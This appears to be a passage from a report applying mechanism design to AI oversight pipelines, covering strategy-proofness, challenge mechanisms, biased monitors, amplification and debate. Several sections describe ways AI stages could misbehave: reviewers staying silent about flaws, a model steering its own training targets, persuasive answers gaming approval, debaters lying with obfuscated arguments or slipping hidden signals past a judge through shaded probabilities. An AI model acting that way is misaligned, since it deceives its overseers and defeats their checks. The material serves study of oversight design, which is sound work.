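This theorem is useful when the full rules are too complicated to follow. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes how the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up broadcast rights as part of a $19.8 billion spectrum sale in 2017. Deciding which stations could stay on the air meant solving a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million interference constraints, and most bidders lacked the computing power to check the result. But each station only had to decide whether to accept a falling price or keep its licence, and it could see that it was best to quit once the price fell below what the licence was worth to it. An operator could likewise tell reviewer 1 how audits determine its reward without explaining how the pipeline combines the reports.

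The second theorem concerns trust in the planner. Suppose the planner talks to each agent privately and can commit only to promises whose breach that agent could detect. In a sealed second-price auction, a dishonest auctioneer could see a bid of $10, invent a rival bid of $9.99 and charge that. The winner could not tell, so a bidder who valued the item at $10 and expected this would bid less. In a clock auction, the auctioneer could also pretend that a rival was still bidding, but staying until $10 would still be that bidder's best strategy. Li proved that the planner can run a rule with such promises exactly when the rule has an OSP mechanism.

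In the payments pipeline, reviewer 1 can check whether the operator kept a promise to reward it according to the engineer's findings if the operator shows it those findings, but it cannot check a promise to reward agreement with a second reviewer whose report stays hidden. It is also hard for reviewer 1 to verify from a single patch that the engineer audits one patch in ten, so the operator would have to make the random draw public.

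### Agents that cannot plan their own later moves

Obvious dominance still assumes that an agent can plan all its own future moves, which can be hard. In chess, if White can force a win from some position, a winning strategy is obviously dominant there because its worst outcome is a win and no deviation can do better. But finding that strategy may require looking many moves ahead and reasoning backwards from the end. Li notes that real players often miss forced wins that computers have found.

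Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, vary how far ahead an agent can plan. At each decision, the worst outcome of the agent's plan must be at least as good as the best outcome of any other current action, whatever the agent itself does beyond its planning horizon. With an unlimited horizon, this is Li's obvious dominance. With a horizon of zero, it is strong obvious dominance, where the worst outcome after the prescribed action must be at least as good as the best outcome after any alternative, whatever the agent does later. A mechanism in which every agent has a strongly obviously dominant strategy is strongly obviously strategy-proof (SOSP).

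The clock auction is generally not strongly obviously strategy-proof (SOSP). Suppose a bidder values the object at $10 and the price is $6. Staying is not strongly obviously dominant, because the bidder might later make the mistake of staying until $15 and lose $5, which is worse than quitting now. Quitting is not strongly obviously dominant either, because staying might win the object at once for a gain of $4. But the bidder only needs to plan one move ahead. It can stay at $6 and plan to quit at the next opportunity, which earns at least $0. At $7, it can make the same kind of plan again. This sequence of revised plans reproduces the optimal strategy.

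Pycia and Troyan show that in SOSP mechanisms each agent makes essentially at most one choice that affects its own payoff, and it chooses from a menu, as when a shop posts a price. But if a seller posts a price of $8 and approaches buyers in turn, someone who values the object at $9 may buy it before someone who values it at $10 has the chance. A clock auction sells the object to the buyer with the highest value, but no SOSP mechanism can guarantee this when each buyer could have any of three or more values.

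Obvious dominance and strong obvious dominance are the same for a stage that acts only once, because it has no later moves to plan. The difference matters when a model speaks several times, as in debate.

Results for agents with limited foresight also depend on how cautious they are about their own future behaviour. *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (Ferraioli and Ventre, 2024) studies agents who commit to their plan within the horizon and assume the worst about their own behaviour beyond it. Suppose a bidder values an object at $4 in an auction where possible values run from $1 to $5. It plans to stay at prices of $2 and $3, as it should. Beyond those prices, it might mistakenly stay at $5 and lose $1, so in the worst case staying is no better than quitting. This bidder cannot plan to quit and then revise the plan.

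In problems where each agent is either chosen or not chosen, Ferraioli and Ventre found that a mechanism for agents who plan k moves ahead can ask each of them at most k + 2 questions that matter. They also found that performance can drop abruptly as foresight shrinks. In one family of selection problems with 20 possible values per agent, planning eight moves ahead is enough to match the usual guarantee of a greedy algorithm. With less foresight, the result can be arbitrarily far from the best one in some cases.

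### Rules that no mechanism can make obvious

Some rules have dominant strategies but no OSP version. One is *top trading cycles*, a procedure for people who each own one item and want to trade. Everyone points to the owner of the item they like best, anyone in a closed loop trades along it and leaves, and the rest repeat the process. Stating one's true preferences is dominant, but Li proved that with three or more agents no sequence of questions can make it obviously dominant.

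Three reviewers, a, b and c, hold patches A, B and C and may trade them. Each would rather review either of the others' patches than its own. One of them must be the first to answer a question that matters. Suppose it is a, who prefers B to C. If a truthfully points to B, b and c may want each other's patches and trade, which leaves a with A, its least preferred patch. If a falsely points to C, c may want A, and a gets C. The best outcome of lying is therefore better than the worst outcome of honesty. The same argument applies to b and c, so none of them can go first.

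Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, found a similar obstacle in auctions of several items, where the aim is to give the items to the people who value them most. When bidders' values for separate items add up, or when each bidder wants only one item, a well-known mechanism with dominant strategies achieves the best possible allocation and is easy to compute. But in these cases no deterministic OSP mechanism can guarantee more than 1/min{m, n} of the best total value, where m is the number of items and n the number of bidders. This result assumes that bidders never lose by taking part and never receive payments. With ten items and ten bidders, the guarantee is at most a tenth, which the seller could get by bundling all the items and running one clock auction.

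Ron proves a related result for identical items, and a small example shows why a truthful answer cannot be obviously dominant. Two bidders compete for two items, and the first to answer wants one item and values it at $5. If it says so, it may face a rival who wants only the pair and values it at $16. Any mechanism that guarantees more than half of the best total value must then give the rival both items, and the first bidder gets nothing. If the first bidder instead claims to value an item at only $1, it may face a rival who also wants one item and values it at $1. The first bidder then gets an item for at most $1 and gains at least $4.

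The limit depends on how varied the bidders' values can be. If values are additive and every bidder values each item at zero, a known low amount or a known high amount, an OSP mechanism achieves the best allocation. The seller sets every price at the low amount, lets bidders take their high-value items in a first round, and offers the rest in a second round. Bidders profit only from their high-value items, so they have no reason to lie about the others.

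These theorems are about allocating goods. They don't apply to the audit reward for a single report, because no other stage affects that reward. They matter more when an operator wants to share out scarce audits or assign patches based on reviewers' stated preferences.

### Comparing similar strategies instead

One way to make a dominant strategy easy to find is to compare worst cases with best cases. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) describes another, which is to compare strategies that are nearly the same. Suppose a bidder in a sealed second-price auction values the object at $3.50, bids must be whole dollars from $0 to $7, and a tie means no sale. The dominant bid is $4. To compare it with $7, the bidder has to consider highest rival bids of $4, $5 and $6. But bids of $4 and $3 give different results only if the highest rival bid is $3, and then bidding $4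 gains $0.50. Bids of $4 and $5 give different results only if the highest rival bid is $4, and then bidding $5 loses $0.50. From any other starting bid, moving one dollar at a time to a better bid always ends at $4.

The general definition depends on which strategies count as neighbours. One strategy improves on another if it is at least as good in every case and better in some. A mechanism is *local improvement solvable* if repeatedly moving to a neighbour that improves on the current strategy always ends at a dominant strategy, wherever the agent starts. If all strategies count as neighbours, this condition is the same as having a dominant strategy. With fewer neighbours, the condition is harder to satisfy. Suppose an agent can choose 0, 1 or 2, which score 1, 0 and 2 points, and only adjacent numbers are neighbours. Choosing 2 is dominant, but an agent that starts at 0 stays there because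 its only neighbour, 1, scores lower.

An incentive can be simple under one of the two approaches but not the other. In one of Zhang's games, each of two players picks a number and receives that number plus a large multiple of the other player's. Picking the highest number is plainly best, because raising one's number by one adds a point whatever the other player does. But it is not obviously dominant, because the worst payoff from a high number is lower than the best payoff from a low one.

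A team bonus in the payments pipeline has the same effect. Suppose the two reviewers work separately, and reviewer 1 receives the audit reward plus 5 points whenever reviewer 2's report is correct. Reviewer 1 is certain the flaw is real.

| Average payoff to reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 is correct | Reviewer 2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | 6 | 1 |
| Stay silent | 4 | −1 |

Reporting is always worth 2 points more than silence. But it is not obviously dominant, because reporting could earn as little as 1 and silence as much as 4. Li's standard would count this bonus as a complication, although it barely makes the choice harder. (In a chain, where reviewer 2 reads reviewer 1's report first, the bonus can destroy dominance altogether, since reviewer 2 might respond to an honest report by making a mistake. A later section explains why dominance and obvious dominance coincide in such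 chains.)

Conversely, a winning strategy in chess is obviously dominant, and solving a Sudoku puzzle is even strongly obviously dominant, because the puzzle has no opponents and only the correct solution is rewarded. But Zhang points out that neither is local improvement solvable when neighbours differ by a single move or cell. If two Sudoku cells are wrong, correcting one still leaves the puzzle unsolved and earns no reward.

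Whether a problem is local improvement solvable depends on which choices count as neighbours. Zhang treats choices as neighbours if they differ by the smallest change their presentation suggests, such as one dollar in a bid or one swap in a ranking, so presenting the choices differently could change the answer. Sudoku becomes local improvement solvable if any two completed grids count as neighbours, though it is no easier to solve.

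For a trained stage, local improvement may be the more relevant kind of simplicity, because training favours whatever scores better than the model's other attempts rather than comparing worst cases with best cases. Suppose a patch has flaws on lines 14 and 90, and the engineer's audit finds both. One scheme rewards reviewer 1 only if it lists exactly those two lines, and another gives a point for each real flaw and deducts one for each false one. Under either scheme, listing both flaws is an obviously dominant strategy for a reviewer that knows them. But if reviewer 1 starts out flagging each of the two lines in only 1% of its attempts, independently, it will list both about once in 10,000 attempts. Until then, the first scheme gives it no reward to learn from, while the second can reward it for finding just one of the flaws, which happens in about one attempt in fifty.

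## Can later stages discipline earlier ones by backward reasoning?

In the first section, reviewer 1 could stay silent about a flaw because it expected reviewer 2 to dismiss any objection. Backward reasoning rules this out. Reviewer 2 would earn a point by upholding a sound objection, so reviewer 1 has no good reason to expect a dismissal. The silent equilibrium is therefore not *subgame perfect*, the economists' term for an equilibrium in which every player's strategy remains best at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches.

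Subgame-perfect implementation uses backward reasoning as a design tool. The designer writes a sequence of moves in which a later player can challenge an earlier report, and chooses the payoffs so that the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is honest. This appeals to operators because a later stage that already knows whether the work is sound does the checking, so no engineer has to. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed in *Subgame Perfect Implementation* that if players can pay each other in money or some other private good, a designer can implement almost any rule for choosing outcomes in at most three stages.

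### A sale with a challenge

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the method with a sale. A good is worth $14 to the buyer if its quality is high and $10 if it is low. The buyer and the seller both know the quality, but a court cannot verify it, so their contract cannot tie the price directly to quality. The aim is for the buyer to pay the true value.

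1. The buyer announces the quality. After "high", the buyer pays $14 and the game ends.
2. After "low", the seller either lets the announcement stand, in which case the buyer pays $10, or challenges it.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of $9 and may buy the good for $6. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives both the $6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays $9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

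Suppose the quality is high, but the buyer has announced "low" and the seller has challenged. The buyer loses the $9 fine whether or not they accept the offer. Accepting is worth $14 − $6 = $8 and refusing is worth half of $14, or $7, so the buyer accepts. The seller can foresee this and challenges, because challenging earns $15 and not challenging earns $10. The buyer can foresee the challenge and announces "high", because lying would leave them with $14 − $6 − $9 = −$1, while honesty would leave them with $0.

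If the quality is low, accepting the $6 offer is worth $4 to the buyer and the coin toss is worth $5, so the buyer would refuse. Only a buyer who lied wants to accept the offer. Challenging an honest announcement would therefore leave the seller with 5 − 9 = −$4 instead of $10, so the seller lets it stand.

Glazer and Rubinstein argued in 1996 that a sequence of moves acts as a guide to solving a game. Without the sequence, the buyer and the seller would have to pick complete plans at the same time, from a table like this one for a high-quality good.

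| Payoffs in dollars (buyer, seller) | Seller would challenge "low" | Seller would let "low" stand |
|---|---|---|
| Announce "high" | 0, 14 | 0, 14 |
| Announce "low", then accept the offer | −1, 15 | 4, 10 |
| Announce "low", then refuse the offer | −2, −2 | 4, 10 |

The buyer can discard the bottom row, which is never better than the middle row and sometimes worse. With that row gone, challenging is never worse for the seller than letting the lie stand, so the seller can discard the right-hand column. Announcing "high" is then the buyer's best plan. Players looking at the table have to find this order of elimination themselves, whereas in the sequential game they can start from the last move and work back.

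The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium, but not a subgame-perfect one. The buyer lies and plans to refuse the offer, and the seller, expecting a refusal, lets the lie stand. The silent equilibrium of the two reviewers works the same way.

The backward reasoning that rules out a lie requires beliefs about beliefs. The buyer's last decision requires no beliefs about the seller. But the seller should challenge a lie only if the chance that the buyer will accept the offer is above 12/17, or about 71%, and the buyer should tell the truth only if the chance of a challenge is above 80%. So to tell the truth, the buyer must be more than 80% sure that the seller is more than 71% sure that the buyer will accept. The seller must also remain this confident in the buyer's rationality just after hearing an announcement that, according to the theory, a rational buyer would never make.

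### Small doubts about the facts

So far, the buyer and seller have both known the quality for certain. Aghion and colleagues instead give each a slightly unreliable impression of it. Suppose half of all goods are high quality, the buyer's impression is wrong once in 10,000 times, and the seller's about once in 100.

Suppose the seller has a good impression and the buyer announces "low". If the seller expects honesty, she infers that the buyer had a bad impression. Under the pattern of errors that Aghion and colleagues use, the odds are then 200 to 1 that the quality is low, so she doesn't challenge. But this lets a buyer with a good impression save $4 by announcing "low", so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Equilibria in which the players randomize do not come close to honesty either, however small the errors become.

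With another pattern of errors, the lying equilibrium from the table returns and also meets the stricter test. The buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would take it as a sign that the quality was low after all and refuse the offer.

Aghion and colleagues prove that this second problem affects every sequential mechanism that has finitely many moves and implements a rule that is not *Maskin monotonic*. A rule is Maskin monotonic if an outcome that is right in one situation stays right in any other situation where nobody ranks it lower. A sale at $10 is right when the quality is low. When the quality is high, the buyer likes that sale at least as much and the seller likes it equally, so a monotonic rule would have to keep the price at $10. Mechanisms in which everyone moves at once can implement only monotonic rules. Sequential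 mechanisms seemed able to implement others as well, but arbitrarily small errors can remove that advantage.

The rule an operator wants can fail the same condition. Suppose the solver always wants its patch accepted and the reviewers' preferences do not depend on whether the patch is sound. A monotonic rule that accepts a sound patch must then accept a flawed one too, because no stage ranks acceptance lower when the patch is flawed. The theorem shows only that a bad equilibrium exists, and the stages might never play it. The failure of honesty in the first example is more worrying, because it arises when the first party to report knows much more than the challenger. A solver usually knows more about its own patch than a weaker reviewer does, and a reviewer that trusts the solver's report over its own reading will not object.

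### Buyers who refuse a good offer

People also depart from the theory when they know all the facts. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, tested a similar mechanism in the laboratory. The seller chose high or low effort, making the good worth 260 or 120 to the buyer. The buyer then announced a value, and the price rose with the announcement. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and was offered the good at 5 above the announced value. If the buyer accepted, the seller received that price and the fine. If the buyer refused, there was no trade and the seller also paid 250.

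The theory predicts no lies. Fehr and colleagues (2021) report in their online appendix that buyers understated the value by a small amount in 54% of cases after high effort and 61% after low effort. After high effort, sellers challenged only 26% of these small lies, and buyers refused 94% of the offers that followed those challenges.

The refusals look like retaliation, which cost buyers little. A buyer who announced 240 for a good worth 260 received an offer at 245. Refusing it cost the buyer 15 and the seller 745, since the seller ended up with −250 instead of 495. Anyone willing to give up about two cents to cost the other side a dollar would refuse. Both sides also anticipated this. After high effort, 82% of buyers thought that a seller would never, or was unlikely to, challenge an announcement of 240, and most sellers who faced a small lie expected a refusal.

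Confusion explains only part of this. If buyers merely made random mistakes, they would still accept more often than they refused, because accepting paid more. Fehr and colleagues also ran a version with longer instructions and six practice rounds against a computer that followed the theory. Small lies after high effort fell to 19%, and sellers challenged 72% of them, but buyers still refused about half of all justified challenges. A buyer and seller together earned 54.5 on average, although they could have earned 90 without the mechanism. When participants could choose, buyers opted out 57% of the time.

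Smaller fines caused a different problem. In a version with lower prices and a fine of 80, buyers announced the lowest possible value, 100, in 41% of cases after high effort, partly to play safe. A buyer who announced 100, faced a challenge and accepted the offer was sure to earn 75 (260 − 105 − 80), while an honest buyer would lose 80 if the seller challenged anyway and the buyer refused the overpriced offer.

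Fehr and colleagues then redesigned the mechanism to make use of resentment. The buyer and the seller announce the value at the same time, and if the announcements differ, the seller pays a fine before deciding whether to challenge. An honest seller therefore already has a grievance against a lying buyer when making that decision. After high effort, 75% of buyers' announcements were truthful in the first phase of the experiment and 94% in the second. In 2023, Chen, Holden, Kunimoto, Sun and Wilkening published a more general fix, which also starts with simultaneous reports and moves to a second stage only if they differ. They proved that truth-telling in this design is robust to small doubts about the facts, and the design performed well in their experiments.

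A language model may feel no resentment, so an operator should not read these percentages as forecasts. Even without resentment, the mechanism has a weak point, because all of it depends on a last decision where the right choice is worth only 15 points more than the wrong one. That decision comes up only after a lie and a challenge, so a model in training would get a weak and infrequent signal about it.

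### A weak monitor that sets a stronger model's reward

A shorter sequence needs fewer beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues study a two-stage sequence in which a weak monitor moves first and a stronger model, the actor, moves second. The actor chooses a number a, such as a setting in the payments program. The right value θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the actor sees it. The human loses (a − θ)². The actor's target is θ + b, the monitor's is θ + w, and each loses the squared distance between a and its own target. The monitor cannot do the actor's job, but it knows the actor's bias b, perhaps from its written reasoning.

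Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. The human can give the monitor one of three powers. Under approval, the monitor either lets the actor choose freely or fixes a at 0.5. With permission sets, it decides which values the actor may choose. With reward design, it sets a reward for each value, and the actor adds that reward to its own payoff.

| Monitor's power | How the monitor uses it | What the actor chooses | Human's average loss |
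|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Lets the actor choose freely | θ + 0.3 | 0.090 |
| Permission sets | Forbids values above 0.9 | θ + 0.3, but at most 0.9 | 0.063 |
| Reward design | Deducts 0.4 × a | θ + 0.1 | 0.010 |

Under approval, the monitor loses 0.04 if the actor chooses freely and 0.093 if a is fixed at 0.5, so it approves. The human would lose slightly less from the fixed value (0.083) than from the actor's free choice, so the monitor's bias leads it to approve an actor that the human would overrule. Under reward design, the deduction cancels 0.2 of the actor's bias, and the monitor leaves the remaining 0.1 because that is its own bias.

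Giving the monitor more power can leave the human worse off. If the actor has no bias, approval causes the human no loss, while a monitor that controls rewards would introduce its own bias and a loss of 0.01. If the actor has either a bias of 0.3 or none, then by the paper's formulas approval is best for the human when the probability of bias is below about 9%, permission sets are best from there to about 12%, and reward design is best above that.

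Bergemann and colleagues remove the last 0.01 by restricting the monitor to a menu. The monitor reports the actor's bias as b̂, and the report determines the actor's reward:

- −2b̂a for any a from 0 to 1
- 0.64 − 3.6b̂ for the extreme value a = 1.8
- 0.64 + 1.6b̂ for the extreme value a = −0.8

All other values are forbidden. The first line makes the actor behave as if its bias were b − b̂, so it chooses exactly θ after an honest report. Without the extreme values, the monitor would report 0.2, keep the actor at θ + 0.1 almost everywhere and lose almost nothing. The two extreme rewards make the actor punish this lie. After a report of 0.2, the actor gains 1.6(θ − 0.9) by choosing 1.8 instead of 1, so it chooses 1.8 whenever θ is above 0.9.

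| Monitor's report (true bias 0.3) | What the actor chooses | Monitor's loss | Human's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | θ + 0.1, or 1.8 if θ is above 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
| 0.3 | θ | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.4 | θ − 0.1, or −0.8 if θ is below 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.081 |

Honesty is the monitor's best choice, and the human's loss disappears. The human needs to know only a limit on the size of the monitor's bias, not the bias itself. Values of 1.8 and −0.8 are extreme enough for any monitor bias up to about 0.18 in either direction.

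The table also shows that if the monitor sincerely but mistakenly believes the actor's bias is 0.2, the human loses 0.081, nearly as much as under plain approval. As in the sale, the threat that keeps reports honest does harm when someone is wrong about the facts.

The actor needs no beliefs about the monitor, because it sees θ and its reward and picks the best value. The monitor needs one level of belief. It has to know the actor's bias and trust that the actor responds to reward as the design assumes. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy for the monitor. Suppose the actor's bias is 0.3, but it gives the reward only half the expected weight. An honest report then leaves the actor aiming at θ + 0.15, and the monitor does better by reporting 0.4, which brings the actor to θ + 0.1.

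Still, the monitor never has to consider what the actor thinks of it, so the design meets the standard of strategic simplicity from the previous section. The monitor is in the same position as the committee chairperson in Börgers and Li's example.

### Longer chains

Each further stage adds a level of belief about the other stages' rationality. Suppose the human brings in a second monitor to set the first monitor's rewards. The second monitor has to know the first monitor's bias, trust that the first monitor responds to reward, and trust that the first monitor expects the same of the actor. In a chain of n stages solved backwards, the last stage needs no beliefs about the others' rationality, the one before it needs one level, and the first needs n − 1. Under the audit reward, no stage needs such beliefs, however long the chain is.

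People cope badly with long chains of backward reasoning. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014), in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, limited their mechanism to two steps of it because of earlier experiments by others. In one, sequential mechanisms with 8 and 12 stages and correct incentives did worse than a four-stage mechanism with wrong incentives. Current language models may reason backward more reliably than students do, but the first stage also needs to be confident that every later stage will do so.

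Training the stages in reverse order could replace some of these beliefs. In the sale, a model playing the buyer would first learn to accept the $6 offer after a lie, the seller model would then learn to challenge lies, and the buyer would finally learn to be honest. Neither model would have to reason about the other. But once the buyer is honest, the seller stops challenging, and training no longer reinforces the buyer's habit of accepting the offer. If later training weakens that habit, the seller loses its reason to challenge lies, and the buyer then loses its reason to be honest. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep deliberately feeding false reports into the pipeline at every stage whose response matters.

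## What do amplification, debate and related methods assume about each stage?

AI safety researchers have designed several oversight methods, most with an argument for why honest work should be rewarded. These arguments differ in how much they assume about the other stages.

| Method | What earns a stage its reward | What the guarantee assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Predicting an overseer's answer | The overseer's answer is good and does not react to the prediction |
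| Recursive reward modelling | Approval from an evaluator with AI assistants | The assistants notice flaws |
| Debate | Winning before a judge | The opponent can find and expose lies |
| Prover-estimator debate | Predicting errors in the opponent's probabilities, or avoiding them | The opponent knows what the prover knows and adapts to it |
| Rewinding | Convincing a verifier | Nothing, as there is no other AI stage |
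| Single-step approval | An overseer's approval of the present step | Nothing about later stages, but the overseer judges steps well |

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks that no person can perform or judge alone. Suppose the question is whether the patch to the payments program is sound. An overseer splits it into subquestions, such as whether the patch handles an empty input and whether it rounds amounts correctly. Copies of the model answer these, and the overseer combines their answers into a verdict. The model is then trained to predict that verdict from the original question alone. As the model improves, its copies give better answers, which improve the overseer's later verdicts.

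Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program as the overseer. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

The model has the same incentive as a forecaster. Suppose the overseer and the copies will call the patch flawed with probability 80%. A standard training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual verdict. The average loss is 0.50 if the model states 80%, 0.69 if it states 50% and 0.93 if it states 99%, so an honest forecast is best. The model needs a first-order belief about the verdict, but its forecast does not affect the verdict.

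An honest forecast of the verdict can still be wrong about the patch. If every copy misses the crash on an empty input, the verdict will be "sound", and the model does best by predicting "sound" even if it has detected the crash.

The incentive is also less simple when an answer can influence its own target. Suppose the overseer reads the model's answer first, and a confident "sound" would make them say "sound" 95% of the time. The model can then cut its average loss to 0.20 by stating 95% for "sound". It could also influence targets indirectly, because its copies' answers help to build the targets for other questions. A model optimizing for low total loss could give subanswers that make later verdicts easier to predict. Supervised learning on one question at a time does not reward this, because it treats each target as fixed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020)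 describes a version in which the overseer, with the model's help, also inspects the model during training, which might catch such steering.

Christiano and colleagues expected that in many applications the assisted overseer would instead provide a reward function for the model to maximize. The overseer would then judge an answer after seeing it, and a persuasive answer could score higher than a correct one.

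Recursive reward modelling, the subject of *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), always works this way. People first train an agent on a model of their ratings. That agent helps them rate the work of a more capable agent, which then helps them rate the next one. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives the example of a helper trained for traffic planning. The top agent gets reward for whatever the assisted evaluator approves, so which output gets the most reward depends on what the helpers will detect. This is the same approval reward as in the first section, except that reviewer 2 is better informed.

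### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. For example, if Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, Alice might object that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob might reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only one of the many lines of argument the agents could have pursued.

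Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both agents will tell the truth in every equilibrium.

They also describe a debate about a long computation in which the judge has to do very little. Suppose Alice states the balance after the patched program has processed 1,024 payments in order, and also the balance halfway through. Bob says which half contains an error. Alice then states the balance in the middle of that half, and so on. After Bob's tenth accusation only one payment is left, and the judge checks it.

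| Alice's chance of winning | Bob always finds the half with the error | Bob picks halves at random |
|---|---|---|
| True balance | 100% | 100% |
| False balance, with one payment processed wrongly | 0% | 99.9% |

Alice wins by telling the truth whatever Bob does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her, and even an obviously dominant one. But lying reliably loses only if Bob is good at finding errors. If Bob guesses, lying wins almost as often as honesty, and if he never objects, it wins every time.

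The difference matters in training because a bad strategy disappears faster when its disadvantage is larger. Against the guessing Bob, that disadvantage is one debate in 1,024. When Alice is honest, Bob loses whatever he says, so his reward doesn't keep him practised at finding errors. Irving and colleagues warn that this could cause a cycle in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies, then one returns to lying and wins for a while. The solver and reviewer in the second section went through much the same cycle.

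Irving and colleagues also assume that the debaters are about equally strong, since a debater may be unable to refute a much stronger opponent. Using the same model for both sides satisfies this assumption. In their one experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that saw nothing else. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

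The original theory gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have to search through more possibilities than any real model could to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) removes this assumption for the honest debater. If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs to do work proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest debater still wins with at least a fixed probability against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

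When human judgements are uncertain, an honest debater's guaranteed chance of winning can be as low as two thirds. Honesty is then no longer a dominant strategy, because a lie might win nine times out of ten against a weak opponent. An honest debater can count on its two thirds without any beliefs about its opponent, but it needs such beliefs to know whether lying would win more often.

The number of judgements may not grow with T, but it can still reach millions for a single dispute. The version for uncertain judgements settles a disputed step by drawing 192d² log 100 samples, where d is at least 150 if errors in individual steps carry through to the result at full size. The proof that gives this figure does not try to minimise it, so a practical protocol would presumably use far fewer samples.

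Even when the right side wins, a debater can pass on hidden information. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study the same protocol, in which a debater reports a probability for each step of a computation and the judge tolerates small errors. The debater can signal a hidden fact by shading its reports slightly up or down, and the amount of information it reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues add a check for errors that persist in one direction over several rounds, which reduces this signalling but does not eliminate it. In the payments pipeline, a solver could use such signals to influence a later stage even if every verdict about its patch were correct.

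### Prover-estimator debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate can also fail when both sides know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that she is wrong. Alice then divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob would have to factor the number to identify a range that does, and no known method does this efficiently on an ordinary computer. The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it arose in experiments with human debaters.

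Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a large patch, this would mean explaining every line completely. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but changes Bob's job from finding the flaw to estimating probabilities.

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is, and Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from that probability agrees with her.
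2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw from these shows whether the claim would hold. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

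Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Alice claims that a flawed patch is sound and splits this claim into ten subclaims. Both know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%, and says that exactly one is false. Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a human then judges that subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average she gains nothing from her lie, and Bob doesn't have to find the flaw.

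A dishonest Bob could give the same numbers for a *sound* patch. He would be completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on each subclaim, so an honest Alice could be rewarded for only a tenth of his error in the next round. The protocol therefore raises the stakes by a factor of ρ each round and requires Alice's argument to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

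An argument with ten parts that must all hold has ρ = 10, because ten small chances of error can add up. Arguments that pool evidence do better. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4, however many studies there are. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the first version's main theorem, which had defined stability differently.)

With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover with a stable argument can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, where the last round is worth up to one point. For four levels, this minimum is 1/1,024 if ρ = 4 but 1/100,000 if ρ = 10. At ρ = 10, the protocol has no advantage over having Bob challenge subclaims at random.

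The honest prover can count on this minimum whatever Bob does. The limit on a dishonest prover is weaker because it requires an estimator tailored to that prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore state their result for a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. If Alice leads, has stable arguments and can answer her own subclaims, she almost always gives the right answer. But she has reason to be honest only if she expects Bob to respond well, and Bob must know which of his errors she could detect. In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, a single honest strategy works against every opponent.

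The proof also does not show how to train such a Bob. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. His size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims.

Barnes raised a more basic objection in reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the first version. She had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, which the protocol does not do. It stays safe by giving any unstable argument a low score, honest or not, so an honest solver whose argument is correct but unstable also loses. She did not think the result should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. Irving agreed, and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets built to expose obfuscation.

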